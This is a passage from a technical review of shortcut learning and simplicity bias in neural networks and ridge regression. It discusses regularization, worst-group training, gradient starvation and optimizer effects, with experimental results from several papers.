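where v is the smallest variance that the spurious feature has left, in any direction, once the core feature is known. In the two-variable example, v is 1 − α². The bound allows more reliance when the spurious feature is simpler or more closely tied to the core feature, but an upper bound cannot show that reliance actually rises, so the experiments matter here.

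On artificial Gaussian data with d = 400, C was near zero for tiny λ, rose to a peak at a λ of about 1, and then fell. In-distribution error was lowest at a smaller λ than the one where C peaked. Raising the largest spurious eigenvalue increased C. A version of Color-MNIST with only zeros and ones gave a similar curve that peaked at a λ of about 10. Under the settings in the paper's appendix, colour matched the digit on about 93 per cent of the training images.

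A test on ordinary photographs used 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, with the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and increasing amounts of random noise added to the surrounding pixels. C fell as the noise reduced the largest eigenvalue's share of the background's total variance. In-distribution error rose, as expected if the background had been helping the model classify the images. However, the noise also hides any information the background carries about the class, so this experiment can't show whether C fell because the background became less simple or because it became less informative.

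The theory concerns regression with squared error, which limits what it implies for classifiers. Bombari and Mondelli do show that when outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the error on data with independent core and spurious features is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), so a C of 0.6 implies an error of at least 0.4. But a low C under a heavy penalty is not evidence that a classifier has stopped using the shortcut, because the penalty lowers C partly by shrinking every output. In the two-variable example, C is only 0.07 at λ = 10, although the spurious weight is then 88 per cent of the core weight.

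### The hidden penalty in wide models

Linear regression without a penalty avoids the spurious feature, but Bombari and Mondelli found that a two-layer neural network still relied on it substantially even when λ was close to zero, on both Color-MNIST and the boats and trucks. They explain this with a random-features model, a network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while training adjusts only the output layer.

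The explanation starts by splitting each hidden unit's response into a part proportional to its input and a nonlinear remainder. Ridge regression can make its predictions using only the similarities between pairs of examples. In a very wide random-features model, the similarity between examples i and k is approximately

μ₁² (zᵢ · zₖ)/(2d) + μ̃² if i and k are the same example

μ₁² (zᵢ · zₖ)/(2d) otherwise

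where z is an input, μ₁ is the strength of the linear part and μ̃² is the combined squared strength of the remainder. The remainders of two different examples are almost unrelated, so they only increase each example's similarity to itself. An explicit ridge penalty has exactly this effect on the calculation.

In practical terms, every training example gets a direction of its own, through which the model can correct that example's output without changing the others. The linear part no longer has to fit the labels exactly, so it settles where a penalized regression would. The corrections contribute almost nothing on a new photograph. The model's predictions there match those of linear regression with a penalty of

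λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p)(λ/μ₁²)

where p is the number of hidden units. The first term remains when λ is zero. It depends on the activation function and on the ratio of inputs to examples. Widening the network further does not increase it, although the proof requires p to be well above n from the start.

Changing the activation function tests this directly. With 2,000 examples and 800 inputs, Bombari and Mondelli estimate a hidden penalty of about 0.05 for tanh, a common S-shaped activation, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear one. At λ = 0, the tanh model relied on the spurious feature and the nearly linear one hardly did. In the two-variable example, a penalty of 0.05 gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.15. The theorem does not cover networks that also train their first layer, so its agreement with the two-layer network is only qualitative.

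### Strong penalties and worst-group training

Earlier work found that strong penalties could make classifiers much less dependent on shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this dependence in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and placed them on backgrounds from another, mostly putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

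They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. On each dataset they trained a ResNet-50 to minimize either the average loss (ordinary training) or the loss of whichever group currently does worst (worst-group training). The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent.

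| Regularization | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, worst-group | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard L2 penalty | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The standard λ was 0.0001, and the strong λ was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the data, is a form of implicit regularization.

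Under ordinary training, the strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on both datasets. The drop was drastic on Waterbirds, although average accuracy there fell only from 97.3 to 95.7 per cent. The ridge result was in the same direction. When combined with worst-group training, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy.

The training accuracies explain the difference. With the standard penalty, the networks fitted nearly every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Average loss and worst-group loss were both close to zero, so switching the objective from one to the other could make little difference. With the strong penalty, the networks could no longer fit every image. Under ordinary training they made their errors on the rare images, because those errors added least to the average loss. Accuracy on the worst training group in Waterbirds fell to 35.7 per cent, compared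 with 97.5 per cent under worst-group training.

The penalty may not have worked by preferring simple functions. Van Laarhoven's analysis implies that an L2 penalty on most of ResNet-50's weights mainly changes the effective learning rate, because the network contains batch normalization. Early stopping produced the same pattern without a stronger penalty, which suggests that the effect came from preventing a perfect fit. The result also did not extend to text. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, a stronger L2 penalty left worst-group accuracy the same or lower. Worst-group training with early stopping still raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7 per cent, compared with 66.0 for ordinary training with early stopping.

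### Memorizing the exceptions

Some of the same researchers then varied model size instead of the penalty in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), reweighting the training examples so that each group had equal total influence. On CelebA, they trained a smaller ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent, while networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60 per cent. On Waterbirds, they fed the output of a fixed, pretrained network into random-features models. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6 per cent, with only 90 random features, while models that fitted all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4 per cent. On both datasets, average error fell as model size increased.

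The large models classified the rare training images correctly but failed on new images of the same kind, so Sagawa and colleagues inferred that the models had learned the shortcut and memorized its exceptions. Simulations supported this inference. When 90 per cent of the examples followed the spurious correlation, worst-group error rose from 28.5 per cent for the best small model to about 55 per cent for very large ones. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones.

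Their theory explains the choice by the size of the weights. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature, and many random noise features. The noise features form a vector that gives each example its own direction, and S is the squared length of that vector. Correcting one example's score by r through this vector adds r²/S to the sum of squared weights.

Suppose a rule puts a weight of 1 on its chosen feature and must score at least 1 on the correct side for every example. A noiseless spurious feature meets this requirement on every example that follows the correlation. Each counterexample scores 1 on the wrong side, so it needs a correction of 2, which adds 4/S. A core feature with noise of variance 1 falls short on half of all examples, and correcting them adds an average of 0.5/S per example over the whole dataset. The spurious rule therefore needs smaller weights than the core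 rule whenever counterexamples make up less than one eighth of the data. The corrected spurious rule resembles the patched rule from the description-length account, which lists the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues prove their theorem under stricter conditions, with at most one counterexample in 2,001 examples, a noisy core feature and a nearly noiseless spurious feature. Under these conditions, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model with no noise features, trained with reweighting on a limiting case of the same data, has a worst-group error below a quarter.

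In this theory, reweighting the examples cannot help the large model. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, minimizing logistic loss with an L2 penalty that shrinks towards zero always leads to the separating rule with the smallest weights, however much each example counts in the loss. An overparameterized classifier has many perfect solutions, and the penalty determines which one training finds, so a vanishing penalty can select the shortcut. A regression with enough examples to determine the true weights has only one best solution, so a vanishing penalty gives those weights.

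A stronger penalty keeps the model from memorizing its training examples, so reweighting their errors changes the fitted classifier. Reweighting then works because it can remove the spurious correlation. In the two-variable formula, if 5 per cent of examples are counterexamples and each counts 19 times as much as the others, the correlation α in the weighted data is zero. The spurious weight, αλ/D, is then zero at every λ, and the penalty shrinks only the core weight. Consistent with this, Sagawa and colleagues report that stronger regularization reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, though it raised their average error somewhat, and made little difference to small ones.

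*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also found a benefit from penalties. It tested methods that train a classifier to ignore image regions that people have marked as irrelevant. On a dataset with planted decoys, the methods that used weight decay reached almost the same worst-group accuracy whatever share of the images was marked. The paper links independence from the spurious feature more closely to weight decay than to the share of marked images. Weight decay made little difference to one method, which had been tuned to work without it. The training objective in these tests already discourages use of the decoy, so they resemble worst-group training more than ordinary training.

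*Elastic Representation* (2025) penalizes the features a network computes instead of its weights. On CelebA, accuracy on the blond groups rose gradually as these penalties grew, until the penalties dominated the classification loss. The method's worst-group accuracy was clearly higher than that of ordinary training with weight decay. Penalizing features can thus have a different effect from penalizing weights, and the ridge formula does not describe the effect of penalizing features.

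### Hidden common causes

A separate argument for strong penalties comes from research on causation. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) considered inputs that affect an outcome but also share a hidden common cause (a confounder) with it. For instance, the alcohol in wine affects how people rate the taste and correlates with other ingredients. If nobody records the alcohol, a regression attributes part of its effect to those ingredients, and more data from the same source do not correct the mistake.

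Janzing showed that, in an idealized model, the error from confounding has the same statistical distribution as the error from overfitting a small sample. Ridge and the lasso can therefore reduce confounding error even with unlimited data. Tuning the penalty strength λ on held-out data cannot find the right value, because those data contain the same confounding. Janzing's method, ConCorr, estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the unpenalized weights and sets λ accordingly.

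In simulations with 30 inputs, 1,000 examples and confounding, a run counted as a success if its error was clearly lower than that of both unpenalized regression and a model with all weights set to zero. ConCorr succeeded in 69 per cent of runs with ridge and 55 per cent with the lasso. Cross-validation, which chooses λ by repeatedly testing on held-out parts of the data, succeeded in only 8 and 15 per cent, respectively. Without confounding and with 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well.

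Real data gave weaker support. Janzing used an earlier experiment in which a light sensor faced a screen showing a nine-pixel webcam image. A random voltage controlled two lamps, one near the webcam and one near the sensor. With the voltage left out of the regression, ConCorr clearly improved on cross-validation in 3 of 12 cases and was worse in none. On the wine data without alcohol, it reduced the relative error from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso. Setting every weight to zero gives an error of 0.5, so the ridge result is only slightly better than assuming that no ingredient matters. Janzing asked readers not to repeat his claim without its strong assumptions.

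Ridge shrinks weights most along directions in which the inputs vary little. In Janzing's model, confounding distorts the weights most along those same directions, so the penalty removes more error than true signal. In the two-variable example, the low-variance direction is the difference between the core and spurious features, which the model needs to tell them apart. That example and Bombari and Mondelli's model also have no hidden cause whose effect the penalty could correct, because the inputs include everything that determines the label except noise.

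Janzing had conjectured that causal models generally need a stronger penalty than predictive ones. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, tested this mathematically for linear models with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They define a confounding strength ζ, which measures how much of the fitted relationship comes from the hidden cause. With unlimited data, ridge divides all the fitted weights by 1 + λ, and the closest match to the causal weights is at

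λ = ζ/(1 − ζ)

for ζ between 0 and 1. If half of the relationship is due to confounding, the best λ is therefore 1, although the best λ for prediction is 0.

With limited data, the best penalty for the causal model is larger than the best penalty for the predictive one exactly when ζ is positive. This confirms the conjecture under the common assumption that the causal and confounding effects are unrelated. If ζ is 1 or more, the best causal penalty is infinite, so ignoring the data is better than fitting them. If a hidden cause works against the inputs' own effect and makes it look too small, ζ is negative. The causal model then needs a weaker penalty than the predictive one, and its best λ can be zero or negative.

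These gains may not carry over to a classifier. With unlimited data, dividing every weight by 1 + λ improves estimates of the size of an effect but changes none of the classifier's answers. Vankadara and colleagues also test their models on inputs with the same distribution as in training, removing only the hidden cause's influence on those inputs, so a tank in sunshine would be as rare in such a test as in the training photographs.

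## Preference for simple features without an explicit penalty

Without an explicit penalty, the choice among rules that fit equally well depends on the starting weights, how the optimizer changes them, and which functions the network produces most readily. All three often favour simple features. Bombari and Mondelli found one example, a hidden penalty in wide random-features models, but a similar preference appears in ordinary linear regression.

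### Where gradient descent stops

Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and training reduces the squared error. Each step of gradient descent is

w ← w + (η/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Each gradient descent step adds some multiple of each training input to the weights, so the weights remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. Let w be the perfect fit that training reaches. Any other perfect fit is w + v, where v gives every training input a score of zero. Since w is a weighted sum of those inputs, v is perpendicular to w, and the other fit has a larger sum of squared weights, ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². Gradient descent therefore finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, the same one that an L2 penalty selects as λ shrinks towards zero.

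In the tank example with brightness at ±1 and shape at ±0.1, unpenalized training ends with weights of 0.990 and 0.099, which fit the photographs with the smallest possible L2 penalty. A different start or optimizer can change this result. A model that began with a weight of 10 on shape and 0 on brightness would already fit every photograph, so training would not change it. From the original start, Adam would move both weights by equal amounts because it rescales gradients, and it would stop at 0.909 for each, with brightness still supplying 91 per cent of the score.

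Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct answer. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, recount a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues. If a linear rule can separate the two classes, gradient descent approaches the direction that maximises the margin, which is the smallest m in the training set for weights of a given length. This is also the direction of the smallest weights that give every example an m of at least 1. For the tank photographs, the weights are again in the ratio 0.990 to 0.099.

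A single photograph of a tank in sunshine would change this limit to weights of 0 on brightness and 10 on shape. But training can take a very long time to get close to it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rough calculation gives about 24,000 steps before the classifier labels sunny tanks correctly if 5 per cent of the photographs are counterexamples, and about 2.2 million steps if 0.1 per cent are. A classifier whose training stopped much earlier can therefore differ greatly from the limit that a theorem describes.

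### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss causes this delay. An example with margin m influences the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.047 when m is 3 and 0.0025 when m is 6. Once brightness gives most photographs a large margin, they barely change the shape weight, although their shapes are as informative as before.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a version of this effect in which one feature is more frequent than another. If every tank picture is dark but only some show a clear outline, the network quickly learns to use darkness. The pictures with a clear outline then produce only small gradients, so the network is slow to learn to use the outline.

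Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a definition based on strength instead of frequency. They approximated a very wide network by a function that is linear in its weights, and split the training data's effect on it into perpendicular directions, which they call features. Each feature j has a strength sⱼ and a final response zⱼ*, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's response to feature 2:

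dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

They proved this for two weakly coupled features when the first is stronger, but the loss in the proof includes a small L2 term, so the theorem does not strictly cover unpenalized training. The argument about shrinking gradients does not depend on that term.

Their simplest experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to classify points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network separated them using only the horizontal coordinate, which left the boundary very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalization, the Adam optimizer and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

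Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also help. If the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data, ignoring weaker features prevents some overfitting. As with an explicit penalty, whether the effect is useful regularization or a cause of shortcuts depends on the test data.

### Random weights already give simple functions

Part of the preference for simplicity exists before training. Mingard and colleagues studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, which can be labelled in 2¹²⁸ ways, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function each network computed, meaning its outputs for all 128 combinations. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none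 would have appeared twice.

They measured a function's complexity, K(f), by how poorly its list of outputs compresses under a Lempel-Ziv method, which shortens repeated patterns. The probability of a function has an upper limit of roughly

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported this pattern in 2019 for networks of ReLUs, where it hardly depended on how the random weights were distributed. It resembles the prior 2^(−L(h)) that matches a description-length penalty, although nobody had added a penalty.

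One reason networks can favour simple functions without an explicit penalty is that many different settings of the weights can produce the same simple function. Similarly, suppose a computer runs a random string of bits as its program, and a program of L bits ignores everything after its end. The string begins with that program with probability 2^(−L), so outputs with short programs appear most often.

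Mingard and colleagues tested how the bias affects learning by varying its strength. In networks with tanh activations, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with stronger and weaker biases on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted the labels perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training labels, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

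Over 1,000 training runs for each of three targets, the function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Learning a shortcut is the same kind of error, though these tasks contained no spurious feature.

Mingard and colleagues also tested whether an explicit limit on complexity would add anything, by discarding every function above a chosen complexity and gradually raising the limit. The random learner's errors grew steadily once the limit passed the complexity of the target. The strongly biased network's errors hardly changed, because it rarely produced the complex functions that the limit would have excluded. They also cite a comparison, across many datasets and architectures, between trained networks and networks with random weights that happen to fit the training data. To a first approximation, both produced any given function equally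 often. This suggests that much of the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture, and that gradient descent largely preserves it.

### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020) tested how strongly neural networks prefer simple features when several features predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone.

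Their artificial data contain two main types of feature. In a linear feature, one class has values between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a k-slab feature, the two classes occupy k alternating regions, so separating them perfectly takes k − 1 thresholds. A 3-slab resembles the earlier case where a middle measurement means a tank and both extremes mean no tank. Each example has 50 features, and the researchers randomly rotated the data so that no feature matched a single input to the network.

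They also joined real images, placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired 0s with cars and the other paired 1s with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues measured how much the network relied on particular features by shuffling those features among the test examples. They then checked how well the network's scores still ranked the two classes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

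| Data | Simplest feature | Other features | Ranking after shuffling the simplest | Ranking after shuffling all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 artificial features | one linear | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 50 artificial features | one 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Joined images | digit | car or truck | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest feature. Shuffling all the complex features did not change the distribution of scores, so the networks remained just as confident. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they reached 100 per cent accuracy on the same number of artificial examples once the researchers removed the simplest feature. Raising the number of complex features to 249 made no difference.

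The networks had almost no explicit penalty, with an L2 coefficient of 0.0000005 on the artificial data and 0.00005 on the joined images. Raising the coefficient to 0.01 on data with 7-slabs did not change the result, and neither did dropout. SGD (gradient descent on small random batches), Adam and RMSProp all gave the same result with each of four activation functions. Making the random initial weights ten times larger or smaller also had no effect.

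A better starting point helped somewhat. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then replaced a slab it did not use with a linear feature and continued training. The network kept some of its reliance on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature, although it could already classify the data without it. When they mixed the pretrained weights with enough random ones before the second stage, the network ended up using only the linear feature.

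### A less accurate feature can still win

In these experiments the simplest feature was perfectly reliable, so ignoring the others did not reduce accuracy on data from the same source. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature noisy. For 10 per cent of examples, its value fell in a middle zone where it carried no information about the label, which limited any rule using it alone to 95 per cent accuracy. Each of the 49 7-slab features still predicted the label perfectly. With 40,000 training examples, networks trained on the slab features alone reached about 100 per cent accuracy.

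With the noisy linear feature present, six networks of different sizes reached test accuracies of only 94.0 to 94.9 per cent. Shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to about 50 per cent. For each network, the researchers had tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

The training accuracies, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, show that the networks memorized most of the ambiguous examples while continuing to ignore the slabs. Weight decay above 0.0005 prevented the memorization, but the networks still did not use the slabs, which were the better features, and accuracy settled at 95 per cent on both training and test data.

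A common way to improve accuracy is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Such ensembles helped when all the features were equally simple 5-slabs, because different networks used different slabs. On data with few training examples, where single networks reached about 75 per cent accuracy, ensembles of 10 did roughly 20 per cent better. When the data combined a noisier linear feature with 7-slabs, accuracy stayed at 75 per cent for ensembles of 3, 5 and 10, because every network had learned the same linear feature and made the same mistakes.

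Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause errors, also failed to solve the problem on these datasets. It made networks more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still ignored all the complex ones. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same happens more widely, but their evidence comes from data they designed to have a large gap in simplicity between features.

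### Why the other features get no weight at all

An L2 penalty on a linear model gives every useful feature some weight, so the complete neglect of the slabs needs a separate explanation. For a network with one hidden layer, part of the explanation is probably how each unit's weights combine. Savarese and colleagues calculated that the smallest L2 penalty on a unit is proportional to the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. Summed over units, this acts like an L1 penalty on whole units, and L1 tends to put all the weight on the option with the smallest penalty, which here is the linear feature.

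Morwani and colleagues proved a result that fits this explanation for data with one linearly separable feature and any number of others that need a nonlinear boundary. The features are independent of one another once the label is known. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, training without a penalty leads to a maximum-margin network, in which all the active units depend only on the linear feature. The margin here is the smallest score for a given total size of weights, not the distance from the data to the boundary, so a network can maximize this margin while leaving its boundary much closer to the data than necessary.

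The proof requires training to converge, and the gap in the linear feature must be large relative to the values of the other features. Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, where each input has one linear feature, one 3-slab and many noise features. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the linear feature are large, while those on the 3-slab have hardly changed from their random initial values. The first theorem covers the end of training, the second covers the beginning, and neither covers deep networks.

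Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, removed the requirement that a linear rule separate the classes. They start a two-layer network with very small weights. At first, its scores are so close to zero that every example has equal influence, so the units grow independently. A unit with incoming direction v grows exponentially at a rate set by

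G(v) = (1/2n) Σ φ(v, xᵢ) yᵢ

where φ is the unit's output for the input and the labels are ±1. G measures how well the unit's output matches the labels on average. Small differences in G soon become large differences in size. If one unit grows from 0.000001 to 0.1 at a rate of 0.25, another that starts at the same size and grows at a rate of 0.20 reaches only 0.01. The network therefore comes to depend on a few directions, and adding more hidden units does not add any.

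They also showed that the preference strengthens late in training for one nonlinear pattern, similar to the XOR rule that two inputs must differ, under an assumption that they checked by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new tasks, and experiments with joined digits and photographs supported this. Because the suggestion concerns features that will be trained further, it does not contradict the finding that early stopping lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary classifiers on Waterbirds.

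### Cases where networks do use complex features

The features in Shah and colleagues' main experiments were redundant. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) instead used joined images in which the digit only narrowed down the label. The label was the kind of photograph, which could be a car, cat, dog or truck. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and the other digit only with dogs and trucks. In testing, either digit could appear with any photograph.

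The trained network behaved like a decision tree. When the digit was 1, it predicted "car" or "cat" 99.7 per cent of the time, whatever the photograph showed, and used the photograph to choose between them. It labelled 99 per cent of the dogs shown with a 1 as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone, but it correctly distinguished animals from vehicles 97 per cent of the time.

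Du's result may differ from that of the noisy linear experiment because the simple features leave out different amounts of information. Du's digit left two equally likely labels, so the photograph added a full bit for every example. The noisy linear feature left one bit undetermined in only a tenth of the examples, or 0.1 bits on average. If the rules were equally long, then by the crossover formula the complex feature should need ten times as many examples to become worthwhile in Shah and colleagues' data as in Du's. Du's data are also synthetic, and Du acknowledges that such a clear hierarchy may be hard to find in practice.

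A feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, also matters separately from how well the feature predicts the label. According to Shah and colleagues, a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen found that training increased reliance on task-relevant features that could already be partly decoded from an untrained network. This fits the finding in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a network can rely on a more available feature even when another predicts the label better. A faint feature is less available, so a network can favour another feature over it even if their boundaries are equally simple.

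A network can favour an easier task even when the groups are balanced and the data contain no shortcut. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained a network on an easy task, separating flowers from aquatic mammals, together with a hard one, separating medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Both tasks had the same number of examples, and neither contained a planted link between group and label. The network eventually fitted both tasks perfectly, but on test images the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard groups was larger than when separate networks learned each task.

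### The choice of optimizer

Gradient descent often learns features one at a time, and some optimizers change that order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other recent language models. Muon splits the update to each weight matrix into perpendicular directions and takes a step of the same size in each, whereas gradient descent takes larger steps in directions with larger gradients.

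The effect is easiest to see in a two-layer network without activation functions that starts with small weights. Under gradient descent, learning a direction of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s, so the network learns the strongest directions first. Under a simplified Muon, all directions grow at the same speed, and each takes time proportional to √s. If one direction is 100 times as strong as another, gradient descent learns it 100 times faster, while simplified Muon finishes learning the weaker one first, in a tenth of the time the stronger one takes.

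Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small image network on MNIST digits, adding one lit pixel to each image at a position that indicated the correct digit. They tested the network on images without the pixel and on images where it indicated the wrong digit. With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting alone for longer than the one trained with Muon, and it reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. By the end of training, the SGD network depended more on the handwriting and the Muon network more on the pixel.

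The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel bright enough. The pixel was then the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon learned some of the handwriting alongside it. Neither optimizer is safer in general, because a preference for one dominant feature helps when that feature is the core one and hurts when it is spurious. The comparison also uses each network's best accuracy on digits without the pixel. A designer who did not know about the spurious pixel could not choose the stopping point this way.

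Muon's more even learning also had a disadvantage unrelated to spurious features. In a task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, the researchers trained models on 14 of the 49 combinations. The model trained with SGD learned the mapping shared by all the combinations and applied it correctly to the rest. The model trained with simplified Muon fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the others, apparently because it had memorized each training combination separately.

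Shah and colleagues found no difference between optimizers, but they did not test Muon, and the competing features in their data were slabs that no linear rule could use. The handwriting and the lit pixel differed less in how hard they were to learn, so the choice of optimizer may have mattered more.

### Four ways to measure simplicity

These experiments measure simplicity in different ways. Shah and colleagues count linear pieces. Morwani and colleagues count the directions of the input that affect the output, which is the rank of a projection. They call a network biased towards simplicity if the rest of the input does not affect its output, even though another network could use that part to classify well. By this test, networks trained on the Waterbirds photographs were biased. Marty and colleagues' work on the crossover used description length.

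*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measures simplicity bias as a network's sensitivity to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, such as overall lighting, and high frequencies are fine detail. The researchers tested the measure on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. When they made the activation functions of one CLIP model smoother, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure, based on how much the output varies between two images, stayed at about 0.31. For a larger model of the same type, the ratio rose unevenly, with a dip partway, so the new measure is not as consistent as the researchers claim.

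The four measures can rank the same rules differently. In the table, each rule classifies pictures of 1,000 pixels.

| Rule | Linear pieces | Directions used | Frequency ratio | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average brightness is above a threshold | 1 | 1 | very high (simple) | short |
| One particular pixel is above a threshold | 1 | 1 | about 1 | short |
| A sum of all the pixels, with random plus and minus signs, is above a threshold | 1 | 1 | about 1 | about 1,000 bits |
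| The average brightness is in an odd-numbered band out of 1,000 equal ones | 999 | 1 | very high (simple) | short |

The last row also shows that frequency can have two meanings. Chang and colleagues measure the frequency of the image detail that a network responds to, and the rule with 1,000 bands responds only to overall brightness. Other researchers measure how rapidly the output changes as the input changes, and by that standard the rule is extremely complex.

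The distinction affects what counts as a simple shortcut. A rule that reads the lit pixel in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment needs only one linear piece and a short description, but it responds about equally to all frequencies, so a preference for low frequencies would not favour it. Chang and colleagues found that a stronger low-frequency preference was associated with better results on out-of-distribution images, while models with a weaker one resisted direct adversarial attacks better. This may still be compatible with the idea that simplicity bias harms out-of-distribution accuracy, since a network that ignores fine detail avoids shortcuts based on texture but not those based on overall brightness.

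Rank describes the fact that Shah and colleagues' networks used one feature instead of many, but it does not explain which feature they chose, because a rule based on a single slab uses one direction, just as a linear rule does. Counting linear pieces does predict the choice, but nobody had counted the pieces needed for the joined images, where the researchers took it as obvious that digits are simpler than cars and trucks.

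Description length in an ordinary language wrongly predicts which rule the networks choose in the noisy linear experiment. If each threshold takes 10 bits to state, a 7-slab rule is 50 bits longer than the linear rule, because it needs six thresholds instead of one. The linear rule leaves 0.1 bits per example unexplained, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. A learner that minimized the sum of rule length and unexplained bits would switch to a slab rule after about 500 examples, but the networks still used only the linear feature at 40,000. The theory could still be right if the slab rule is more than 4,000 bits longer for the networks themselves, in the sense that they learn it that much more slowly, but Shah and colleagues did not measure this.

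Measuring length in this way makes simplicity depend on the learner, and Bell and Sagun's results support that. They compared how difficult pairs of image classes were to separate for different models, from a small support vector machine to large pretrained networks. The difficulty rankings were similar for some models and considerably different for others. For one of the networks, they also compared each pair's difficulty with the distance between the average images of its two classes. The distance explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in difficulty, so a designer looking only at the data would have had little idea which pairs would be easy for the network.

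## Shortcuts found in real classifiers

Most of the experiments on simplicity bias used data that researchers had built to contain a shortcut, but shortcuts also occur in other data. One case closely resembles the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose account appears in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, ran a project to sort photographs of insects into 54 classes. Student workers photographed the specimens in vials of alcohol, working through one box at a time, and the boxes were sorted by class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich gives no accuracy figures and mentions no test of why the classifier relied on the bubbles.

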